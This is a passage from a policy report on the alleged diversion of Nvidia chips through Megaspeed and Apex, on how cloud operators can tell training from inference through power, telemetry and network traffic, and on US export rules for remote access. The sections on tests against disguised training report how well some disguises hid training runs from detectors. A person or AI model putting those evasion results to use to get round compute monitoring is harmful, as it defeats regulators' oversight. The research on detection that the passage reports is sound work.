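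The evidence that Megaspeed's chips were diverted to China is suggestive but incomplete. Earlier in 2026, Indonesian police searched the local Megaspeed company at the request of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation. Soeriaatmadja (2026), in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, reports that they found server racks that had apparently never been unpacked, and no GPUs. An unnamed Indonesian official alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia and that investigators believed much of it had then gone on to China, possibly by private jet. The empty racks are consistent with this account, but also with a project that never received its chips.

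Bloomberg separately reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Her link to the site doesn't show that the chips came from Megaspeed. According to Bot Mutiny, Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed says that verifiable evidence does not support the press reports about its business. Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed as of 24 November.

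The two suspicions partly conflict. A chip that went to Shanghai can't also be serving remote customers from Malaysia, though some chips could have gone to Shanghai while others stayed. A physical count would help settle whether chips were diverted, and Megaspeed has announced an audit of all its restricted GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. But finding every chip in its rack wouldn't show who had been using them.

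### What Malaysia and Singapore knew

The United States was investigating Megaspeed well before either host government said anything publicly about the company.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2024 | The US Commerce Department opens an investigation into Megaspeed |
| June 2024 | Speedmatrix pledges equipment to Apex |
| April 2025 | Malaysian police start investigating claims that diverted chips pass through the country |
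| June 2025 | US and Singaporean officers inspect Megaspeed; Nvidia puts it on a "no sell" list |
| July 2025 | Malaysia begins to require permits for re-exporting high-performance US AI chips |
| October 2025 | Singapore's police confirm that they are investigating Megaspeed |
| November 2026 | Malaysia's trade ministry denies having cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix; the US blacklists both |

Singapore knew of the concerns by June 2025, when its officers joined the inspection. Four months later, after Cotton's letter, its police said publicly that they were looking into "suspected breaches of our domestic laws". The wording reflects a legal limit, since Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it does act against fraud. Renting chips to a Chinese company wouldn't necessarily be an offence there, but lying to a supplier about where the chips were going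 might be. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November 2026 that the investigation would continue (The News International, *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*, 2026).

Malaysia's police investigation began in April 2025, according to AsiaOne's *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips?* (2026). It concerned the transit of chips through the country, not their use by remote customers. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026) reports that the home minister declined to say whether the authorities had found evidence to support the allegations.

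On 13 November 2026, the trade ministry said that Speedmatrix was a tenant in Malaysian data centres and had brought in its own servers and AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). The ministry said officials had visited the sites only as part of routine monitoring, and it denied that the visits amounted to clearing the company. Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026) points out that the ministry did not explain what it had not cleared the companies of. The ministry was working with customs to find out whether any of the chips had left the country.

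By its own account, the ministry knew the neocloud's name and knew that it leased space and had imported AI hardware. A site visit could have confirmed that servers were in their racks. None of this required Speedmatrix to identify its customers. Importing the chips needed no permit, so there was no application in which to ask who would use them.

Malaysia's own corporate records contained one useful clue, the pledge to Apex. An official who followed it up would have found that Apex's registered address in Singapore was a building leased by Alibaba and its shopping subsidiary Lazada. That would have pointed to Alibaba as having an interest in Speedmatrix's equipment, though not necessarily as the user. But the official would first have needed a reason to look up Speedmatrix.

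At the end of November, the government was still seeking outside information and urged Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed (Free Malaysia Today, *Govt urges Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed*, 2026). A chipmaker should know a good deal about where its products were sold, but it is much less likely to know who rented them afterwards.

### The US blacklist and the landlord's exit

A restriction on one name may achieve little, because a group with several subsidiaries and access to several suppliers can evidently still place orders after one seller refuses. Nvidia made its "no sell" decision in June 2025, and Speedmatrix ordered the 249 GB300 modules from Aivres in July. The order is not evidence that anyone broke a rule, because the joint US statement doesn't say whether Nvidia's list covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries or sales through other companies. Reuters could not confirm that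 the modules ever arrived.

The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List on 23 November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The list bars companies from receiving US-controlled goods without a licence. The department named seven companies, including Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Swiftdata and Apex, and said it would presume against granting them licences. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny stresses that the department did not state in the rule that any diversion took place.

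The rule also shows the limits of listing companies by name. It gives no parent for Apex, so an operator checking its accounts against the seven names would find Apex but no other Alibaba company. It lists PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, although the company is incorporated in Indonesia.

The US government tried to address part of this problem with a rule that extends controls to the affiliates of certain listed companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department agency that runs the Entity List, suspended the rule for a year, until 9 November 2026 unless extended. The rule covers companies that a listed firm owns, so it would not extend controls from Apex up to Alibaba. It also doesn't cover customers who rent from a listed firm.

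DayOne, a Singapore-based data centre company considering a US stock market listing, had leased 18 megawatts to Speedmatrix. Malaysiakini, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that DayOne began telling its lenders on 24 November that it was ending the relationship. Malaysia advised data centres about the seven companies the same day. Faisal (2026), in *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens*, reports a 90-day exit period and calls DayOne the second landlord to leave.

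A landlord can cut off a neocloud without knowing anything about its customers. At 2 kilowatts per accelerator, an 18-megawatt site would support about 9,000 accelerators, and closing it would cut off everyone who rents them, whether a sanctioned company or a university. Landlords can therefore help enforce a ban on a known operator, but closing a site doesn't identify its users, who can look for another neocloud. The closure may also make them harder to trace if the operator's records leave the country with the machines.

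### Where attribution broke down

Attribution needs four links. Speedmatrix's own systems probably contained the first, from hardware to account. The second, from account to legal customer, was in private contracts that named Apex. Malaysia, the host state, had no routine way to obtain those contracts, so it could not follow the links past the account.

Once journalists had the name Apex, they linked it to Alibaba using corporate records and an address. Megaspeed's own owners were harder to trace, though a host that only wanted to know who was using the chips might not have needed to trace them.

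The people who uncovered the arrangement mostly worked from sales, corporate and financial records. The Commerce Department says it first noticed suspicious activity while monitoring possible chip diversion, and it later asked Nvidia for its sales records. Culper described the financing, Cheong and Liang found the pledge, and Reuters obtained the internal contracts. If a host had required neoclouds to report their direct customers, it could have learned Apex's name in 2024, when the monthly service agreements in the records begin. For contracts between Megaspeed's subsidiaries, the host would also have needed to ask who the customer's customer was.

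Knowing who the user was would still not have shown what the chips were used for. Running at 40% of their 44,820-petaflop peak, the chips in Apex's contract would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about six and a half days if they were all used for one training run. They could equally have been used for years only to answer shoppers' questions.

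## How an operator can tell what a customer is running

An operator can often tell, without reading any code or data, whether a customer such as Apex is training a model or running one, because training and inference load the hardware differently.

Heim and colleagues made this argument in 2024, based partly on interviews with six cloud companies, large and small. They distinguished workload classification, which identifies the kind of job a customer is running, from compute accounting, which estimates how much computation the customer has used. Operators already had most of the data needed for both.

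The evidence at the time was promising but limited. Classifiers (programs that sort records into categories) trained on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which covers more than 3,000 GPU jobs, had distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that operators would do as well, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. In April 2026, Ansari still found no systematic test against customers who disguise their work, but several have appeared since.

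### Why training leaves a pattern

Training repeats the same kind of step. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of data. In the backward pass, the software calculates how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. An optimizer then updates the parameters. If several chips are training the model together, they also have to exchange results at each step.

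Inference needs only the forward pass. The chips process a user's prompt all at once (prefill), then generate the answer one token at a time (decode). Inference load tends to rise and fall with demand, while a training run keeps its chips about equally busy day and night.

### Number of chips and time

Billing data are the hardest for a customer to falsify because the operator allocates the chips. A request for tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network suggests large-scale training. The operator can also use the chip-hours to calculate the maximum amount of computation the customer could have done.

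Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days. Even at peak speed, which no real job reaches, the chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 16-bit precision. The operator can therefore rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP on these chips in that month from the chip count and rental period alone. But the customer could have used them for one training run, fifty small ones or a chatbot, and the bill would be the same. The customer could also be doing the rest of a larger run elsewhere.

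### Power

Changes in a chip's power use can reveal what kind of work it is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. From these traces alone, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from the classifier's training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during the optimizer update, probably because memory speed limits this stage.

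Few operators are likely to put a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied whether one meter for a whole facility could detect training. In large training runs, the chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, and their power draw falls by around 30% during each exchange. The method tracks this rhythm as its speed changes. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so a billing meter that records a total every half hour would be too slow.

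The researchers also simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most effective one hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87% of those runs. In small-scale training, the strongest hiding techniques also required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

These figures come from a model of a data centre in which one job has 90% of the peak computing power. They don't show that a meter could pick out one tenant among twenty. Some bulk inference may have a similar cycle, so an alarm is evidence of a repeating cycle, not proof of training.

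Power is a much poorer guide to how much computation took place. The same three researchers start from a simple relation in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026):

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The energy per operation depends on the numerical format, the chip's voltage and even the values of the numbers it multiplies, so the same power trace can correspond to very different amounts of work. Measurements of Nvidia's older A100 chips suggest that, in the worst case, a trace could leave room for undeclared computation equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because undeclared work may use a faster format. One constructed case hid at least 41%. Under the strictest conditions considered, which include re-running the declared work, the limit on undeclared computation fell to 5.9%. An operator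 estimating a job's size should therefore start from chip-hours.

### Traffic between chips

Chips that train a model together send each other updates to its parameters, while a chatbot mostly sends its users text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers this difference large enough to use in enforcing a ban on large training runs. It suggests limiting the connections in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips, so that they could still answer users but couldn't efficiently join a larger training run. An operator can use the same difference just to observe what a customer is running. Heim and colleagues add that a large training run exchanges little data with the internet.

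Huawei Cloud already analyses this traffic, but to diagnose slow training jobs. Network faults often slow these jobs down, and customers prefer not to share the details an engineer would need to find the cause. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has diagnosed jobs without those details since October 2024, on a training platform with hundreds of internal users and partner organisations. Before that, the platform's engineers knew which machines each tenant had rented but not how many jobs the tenant was running on them.

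Network switches record the start time, duration and size of each transfer, and which machines it connected. LLMPrism identifies individual training jobs by grouping GPUs that exchange data, then merging groups that occupy the same servers.

The system then works out how the customer divided the job. In data parallelism, each set of chips has a copy of the model and trains it on different data, so the sets must exchange large messages of varying size at the end of every step. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers of the model and pass each other small, uniform messages. LLMPrism correctly identified every job and its method of division from one minute of records. It reconstructed the timing of the steps to within 0.3%.

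An operator with such a system can tell whether a customer's 2,000 GPUs are working on one training run or twenty, which the bill doesn't show. The records contain no message content, so the method doesn't depend on reading the customer's data. But Huawei tested it on a platform meant for training, with users who had no reason to hide what they were running, so the test gives little evidence of how well the method would separate training from inference on a general-purpose cloud.

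### Memory and numerical precision

High memory use can indicate training, which has to store more than the model itself, but an inference service with many long conversations can fill the memory too. The balance between calculation and memory traffic is also ambiguous. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that 101 of 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 (35%) fell within the range typical of training. Prefill was almost indistinguishable from training. An operator therefore has to follow the readings over time.

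Repeated changes to the model's parameters in memory would be much stronger evidence of training, since ordinary inference doesn't change them. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that operators could not observe these changes. Researchers are also looking for measurements that don't rely on the chip's own reports. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) shows that delays in test calculations and memory access change when a GPU is busy with other work. Measuring these delays could help establish that a supposedly idle chip is in use, but it is far from sufficient to identify the job.

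Numerical precision mainly helps an operator tell AI from other heavy computing. AI work usually uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, while much scientific simulation needs 32 or 64. Counters on the chip can record operations by format, which helps the operator distinguish a language model from a climate model. The counters are less useful for telling training from inference, because both can use the same formats.

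Precision also affects estimates of a job's size. An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second in 16-bit formats and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. H100s also double their speed at 8 bits, so the ceiling for the customer with 1,000 chips would rise to 5.2 × 10^24 operations. Heim and colleagues describe monitoring this detailed as unusual and difficult on bare metal. Precision is also among the measurements an operator loses under confidential computing.

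### A test against disguised training

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari published a test of whether basic chip readings are enough to detect training that a customer wants to hide. They ran 162 workloads on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, in machines with up to eight GPUs. The 1,404 runs took about 117 GPU-hours. Training accounted for 867 runs, 421 of them disguised, and inference for 352. The other 185 included scientific computing, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips.

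The researchers recorded nine readings from Nvidia's standard monitoring software once a second: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data moving in and out of the chip. Collecting them doesn't measurably slow the customer's work, and none contains code, data or model parameters. The researchers then calculated 166 statistics for each short period, such as averages, trends and repeating cycles.

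Their classifier was a random forest, which here combined the predictions of 400 decision trees, each applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the statistics. Over the whole collection, it classified 30-second stretches as training or not with 98.2% accuracy. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else as training. When the researchers left one GPU model out of the training data and tested the classifier on it, accuracy was at least 99.4%, so an operator might not need to retrain the classifier for each new Nvidia chip.

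The researchers then acted as both evader and operator for five rounds, inventing new disguises and retraining the classifier on them. They produced 20 families of disguise, one of which the classifier missed completely before any retraining. In the last round, the evader knew how the previous classifier worked.

| Disguised training in the test | Share detected after retraining |
| --- | --- |
| Disguises that the classifier had trained on | 100% |
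| Unfamiliar disguises, training across several GPUs | 99.6% to 100% |
| Unfamiliar disguises, evader without inside knowledge | 95.2% on average |
| Unfamiliar disguises, evader with inside knowledge | 43% to 87% |

The multi-GPU result matters most to a regulator interested in large runs, since nobody can train a frontier model on one chip. A workload may also be harder to disguise when many chips have to work together. But eight GPUs are far fewer than 16,000, and the researchers tested no job that spanned several servers. They expect larger runs to remain distinctive because the chips must communicate, which seems plausible but needs testing.

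The weak results in the last row come partly from fine-tuning methods that change only a small fraction of a model's parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp had the same difficulty using a current probe. Their classifier caught at least 99% of training under three unfamiliar disguises, but only 48% to 88% of a disguised form of small-scale fine-tuning. Adding a rule that checked for the optimizer update raised the detection rate for this fine-tuning to at least 98%.

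False alarms could be a bigger problem for an operator than one would expect from the headline accuracy. More than 60% of the runs in Rahman and Tajdari's collection were training. If only 2% of the activity on a cloud were training and the error rates stayed the same, about 60% of the alerts would be wrong. The operator could reduce false alarms by waiting for repeated alerts and by ignoring customers with too few chips to matter under the rule. This would suit a regulator looking for large runs, but not one looking for any training at all.

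The test also left out inference services with many simultaneous users, which are common in real clouds. It covered only Nvidia chips, so a host state whose data centre uses Huawei processors can't assume the same accuracy.

The operator may also have trouble getting the readings. They come through Nvidia's driver, which on a pass-through GPU runs inside the tenant's virtual machine. The operator might need the tenant to install a monitoring program, and would then have to make sure the tenant hadn't altered the program's output. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the readings are genuine and say that monitoring an untrusted operator would require tamper-resistant hardware.

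### Checking a customer's declaration

An operator can also ask customers what they are running and look for discrepancies, as Heim and colleagues recommended. This may be easier than recognising every possible kind of training, because the operator only has to check whether its measurements match the declared work.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether a GPU's supply current can reveal hidden training, using 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 with a small language model. Kimpson fitted a detector only to the declared activities, inference and idling. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training. When it ran continuously, it found all 188 hidden episodes in the test, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

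The result depended on good reference recordings. In one test, Kimpson left idling out of the recordings that taught the detector what was normal but included it in those that set the alarm threshold. Idling differed so much from the normal recordings that it raised the threshold above the level training reached. The detector then missed all 188 training episodes, but because it raised no false alarms, it appeared to be working perfectly. Running known training as a check exposed this fault but missed another, in which a little training had got into the threshold recordings. An operator would have to control the conditions when making reference recordings, and would probably have to remake the recordings whenever a customer changed its software.

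### Why the line between training and inference is blurring

Monitoring works best when a customer finishes a long training run before starting inference, but AI companies increasingly mix the two. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, even though the purpose is to change the model.

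Inference can be a large share of the computation. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. If a developer generates four tokens for every one it trains on, generation takes eight operations per parameter and training takes six, so about 57% of the computation is inference. Inference's share of chip-hours may be higher, because generating text one token at a time tends to use chips less efficiently.

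Some developers generate the attempts on separate chips from those that train the model. A classifier that judged each chip alone might correctly label most of such a cluster as inference but miss that the project is training a model. Traffic records could help, since new versions of the model have to move from the training chips to the ones that generate text.

Fine-tuning creates the opposite problem because it can use so little compute. Updating all of a 70-billion-parameter model on a further 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1/200,000 of the EU's threshold. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do this in about 29 hours, and eight could do it in under four. An operator who saw only the chip-hours would have no reason to look more closely, even though the customer might have added a specialised skill or removed the model's safety training.

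Extra computation at inference can also make a model more capable without changing it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a four-billion-parameter model that matched the larger reasoning model o3-mini by generating many solutions and combining them. The paper also notes that reinforcement learning has made models better at using this extra computation, so a developer can replace some early training with later inference.

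Training thresholds don't account for ability gained through compute at inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that might take 10^26 FLOP of training in one system but only 10^24 in another that makes up the difference at inference. The second model would be well below the EU's threshold. Even if an operator correctly classified the model's work as inference and measured the chip-hours accurately, the threshold wouldn't apply.

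### Purpose, data and dangerous abilities

An operator can learn little from hardware measurements about what a model is for. Suppose two customers fine-tune the same model on the same number of chips, one with court judgments and the other with papers on dangerous viruses. Their power use, traffic and bills could be nearly identical. The difference is in the training data, which the operator doesn't see.

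This limits some rules in practice. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and colleagues noted that operators could help check how much computation such a model had used, but not whether its developer had described the data truthfully.

Network traffic sometimes reveals more about purpose. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) covers groups of AI agents that work together by sending requests to a language model. A classifier used the pattern of their encrypted traffic to identify which of ten tasks they were doing, and it was right about 85% of the time. It was still right more than half the time without any information about message size. An operator might therefore recognise a familiar type of task, though choosing from a fixed list of ten is much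 easier than working out what an unknown customer intends.

A model's dangerous abilities are even harder to infer. They depend on its training data, its design and the tools other people later connect to it. Goemans and colleagues point to Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger and found a previously unknown software flaw. Even a model's developer may not anticipate every combination before release. A company that rented out the chips for a system like Big Sleep would probably record it as ordinary inference.

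## Which laws already make cloud operators identify their customers

An operator's records can link chips to an account, and its measurements can suggest what the account is running. Whether the operator must also find out who owns the customer, and whether it must tell a government, depends on the law. Most data centre laws cover the building and the company that runs it. India is one of the few countries that require records of customers. The United States has gone further for certain customers, but under its rules the information goes to the US government even when the data centre is in Malaysia.

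### India's customer records

India probably has the broadest requirement. On 28 April 2022 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the agency that deals with cyber attacks, issued directions to data centres, cloud companies and sellers of virtual private servers and virtual private networks. These firms must record each customer's validated name, address and phone number, the dates of hire, the IP addresses assigned to the customer, and the email and IP addresses used to sign up. They must also record the customer's "ownership pattern" and purpose in hiring the service. They must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves.

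The items on the list help with each of the four links of attribution. The internet addresses help connect a machine to an account, the validated name identifies the legal customer, the ownership pattern points towards the controlling firm, and the stated purpose gives some idea of the workload. The directions set no minimum size and don't single out foreigners, so operators have the same duty whether the customer is a person renting one small server for a week or a company with 10,000 GPUs.

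A host state interested in AI would still find gaps in these rules. The firms keep the records and don't routinely send them to anyone. CERT-In can demand information to respond to or prevent a cyber incident, but that power is less useful to an official who wants to know which companies trained a large model in India last year than to an investigator who already has the address of a server used in an attack. The directions also don't define "ownership pattern", so a customer like Apex might name only its immediate shareholder. A customer could also truthfully give "machine learning" as its purpose for almost any job on a GPU cluster.

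### The US proposal of January 2024

The closest American equivalent is a rule that the Commerce Department proposed on 29 January 2024 but did not finalize under President Biden. It combined duties from two presidential orders. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the department to make US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, because hackers were renting American servers, using them for an attack and disappearing. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large models.

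The first duty would have required every US provider of infrastructure as a service to run a customer identification programme. Providers would have collected each customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, phone numbers and the internet addresses used to log in, and verified the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners. The proposal defined a beneficial owner as someone who substantially controls the customer or owns at least 25% of it. A provider could have sold through a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran a similar programme. This would have dealt with one of the main obstacles in the Megaspeed case, where each party knew only the parties it contracted with.

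The providers would mostly have kept the names. The department would have received a yearly certification describing the checks, from which it could learn whether a company had a procedure but not who its customers were.

Under the second duty, a provider that learned a foreign customer was training a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity would have had 15 days to report it to the government. The report would have identified the customer, estimated the number of operations in the training run, and given the run's expected start and end dates. Foreign resellers would have reported to the US provider, which would have passed the information on.

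The definition of a large model determines how many runs this would have caught. The 2023 order set two main conditions, to apply until the department wrote its own definition. The training had to take more than 10^26 operations, and it had to run on a cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. The hypothetical 100-megawatt site with 50,000 chips described earlier could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days, but the run would not have counted because the site's peak is half what the definition required. Read literally, the definition would also have excluded a run spread over several data centres, which is how the biggest developers have begun to work.

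The department took comments until 29 April 2024 and had not issued a final rule when the administration changed in January 2025. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the 2023 order, which removed the instruction to require training reports. He did not revoke his own 2021 order, so the identity checks kept their legal basis.

Even in full force, the rule would have been of limited use to a host state. It covered US providers, so it would have applied to a Singaporean neocloud only if that company resold US providers' capacity. It also covered only foreign customers, so an American company training a model in Johor would not have been reported. Reports on foreign customers would have gone to the US Commerce Department, not the host state.

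### Customer checks attached to chip exports

The United States has had more success reaching cloud customers through its export controls on chips. These controls still apply after a chip leaves the country, so the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can set conditions on how a foreign owner uses it.

One such condition is the location of a company's headquarters. In November 2023 the bureau began to require a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement applies wherever the subsidiary that signs the order is located and wherever the companies are incorporated. Ignoring the place of incorporation matters because many large Chinese companies, including Alibaba, have a listed parent registered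 in the Cayman Islands.

The bureau moved the headquarters test into the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and four months later announced that it would not enforce that rule, which left the test's status unclear. On 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed that the test still applied, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports of advanced computing* (2026). Data centres that might have received chips without the right licence could keep using them until further notice. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advised exporters and resellers to look closely at the corporate structure and headquarters of their customers and end users.

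These checks covered only the company that received the chips. A Singapore-based neocloud could pass them and then rent the chips to a Chinese company. In 2009 and again in 2014, the bureau had taken the view that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

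The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) lets the US government approve a foreign data centre in advance, after which exporters can ship it chips and other controlled equipment more quickly. US officials can ask about customers while they vet the applicant. But the approval applies to the data centre, and a published list of approved sites would not include their tenants.

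In January 2026, the bureau did ask for tenants' names, though in a narrow setting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened a way to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau, where applications had previously faced a presumption of denial. The bureau now considers them case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions. Several concern remote users:

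- The exporter must give the bureau a list of any intended IaaS users located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or with a headquarters or ultimate parent there.
- It must submit a description of the know-your-customer procedures that the buyer will use to keep out military users, weapons programmes and listed companies.
- If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer won't transfer model weights (the trained parameters) to an end user that the licence application did not disclose, unless the bureau authorises it.

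A Chinese cloud company tells the chipmaker who its customers will be, and the chipmaker tells the US government. The list includes anyone located in China, so it should cover nearly all of the company's domestic customers, however small. It would not include a carmaker in Germany that rents the same chips.

However, a public cloud can't know all its future customers before the chips leave the United States. The rule requires a list of "intended" users and sets no timetable for updating it. The condition on model weights partly makes up for this because, read strictly, it bars a customer who signed up later and trained a model from taking the model away until the bureau authorises the transfer. It is unclear whether anyone would notice a breach. The bureau expected about 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application, which can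 hardly include compiling a cloud company's customer list.

This rule changed little for third countries that host data centres. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for a site in Malaysia, its licence application still faces a presumption of denial, so a customer list is not part of the process.

### The November 2026 rule, step by step

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed the gap for remote rental when it took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies while the bureau takes comments until 19 January 2027. According to the bureau's press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where older rules have "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the official term. Searching recent US rules for "AI"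 may therefore miss the relevant ones.

The rule creates a licence requirement, which arises in the following way.

1. Someone exports a covered item, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a country. The covered items are advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. Building a US chip into a foreign-made server doesn't take it outside the rule, whatever share of the server's value it represents.
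2. That party has "knowledge" that the item is for a data centre that will give computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out.
3. The computing power exceeds 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure that combines a chip's speed with its numerical precision. That corresponds to roughly 750 H100s.
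4. If all of this is true, the party needs a licence, and the bureau decides each application on its merits.

The rule applies to data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries, including those of American companies. It also covers chips already in place. Suppose an operator in Johor bought 5,000 chips for customers in Japan and a year later rents half of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. No chip has moved, but Morrison Foerster explains that a change from a permitted use to a restricted one counts as a transfer. The operator then needs a licence, whether or not it was a party to the original export.

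### Linked data centres and the threshold

The 12,000,000 TPP threshold applies to the total provided to a customer at one data centre or across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator provides a Chinese-owned customer with 7,000,000 TPP in Johor and the same amount in Singapore, neither site exceeds the threshold alone. But if the sites are linked, the total is 14,000,000 TPP and the operator needs a licence.

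This fits how large clouds now work. A scheduler like Microsoft's, which moves jobs among regions, seems to be the kind of link the definition describes, and it might tie together sites on several continents. Two data centres that only exchange backups are a harder case. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest. An operator that did this for its own legal protection would also create a clear record of which machines those customers use.

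It is less clear whose computing power counts towards the total. The bureau's explanation refers to access for "an entity" with the relevant headquarters or parent, while Morrison Foerster describes a total for "companies". An operator might have ten unrelated Chinese-owned customers, each renting 2,000,000 TPP. None comes close to the threshold if it applies to each customer separately, but if the operator has to add them up, the total is 20,000,000 TPP and every customer counts towards it. The second reading would require a much more thorough search, since an operator could not safely ignore its small accounts. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of aggregation among the points companies should consider commenting on.

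Splitting a workload among unrelated operators is easier. The linked-site provision combines facilities that work as a unified whole, so a customer that rents 10,000,000 TPP from each of three separate companies would seem to stay below the threshold at all three, unless their data centres are networked together. The companies would not necessarily know about each other's rentals.

### The 90-day period and the five countries

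Operators that were already serving such customers before 19 November must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue serving them. Whether they meet that deadline depends partly on how fast the bureau works. Under the rule, those that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions". For a neocloud that needs new chips every year or two, losing its supply could well be worse than a fine.

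The deadline matters for attribution because it applies to existing accounts, while many identity rules at first affect only new customers. An operator has three months to identify which current customers have a parent company in China or another embargoed country and measure how much each of them uses.

The rule also now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the exporter, or whoever else makes the transfer, meets certain reporting requirements. A hyperscaler such as Microsoft can therefore bring chips into Johor without this licence, while a local neocloud can't. Both still need a licence under the remote-access provision if they serve Chinese-owned customers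 above the threshold.

The rule also puts some pressure on host governments. The bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

The rule's effect on older contracts is disputed. Wiley's account implies that renting chips to a Chinese company from a third country was generally lawful before November. But the bureau describes its existing controls as covering chips exported "for" companies headquartered in an embargoed country, which might include hardware that a neocloud bought to fill one Chinese customer's order. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable". The Megaspeed records contain several hardware orders that closely match an Apex contract, so the dispute may matter a good deal to the companies involved.

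### What an operator has to find out

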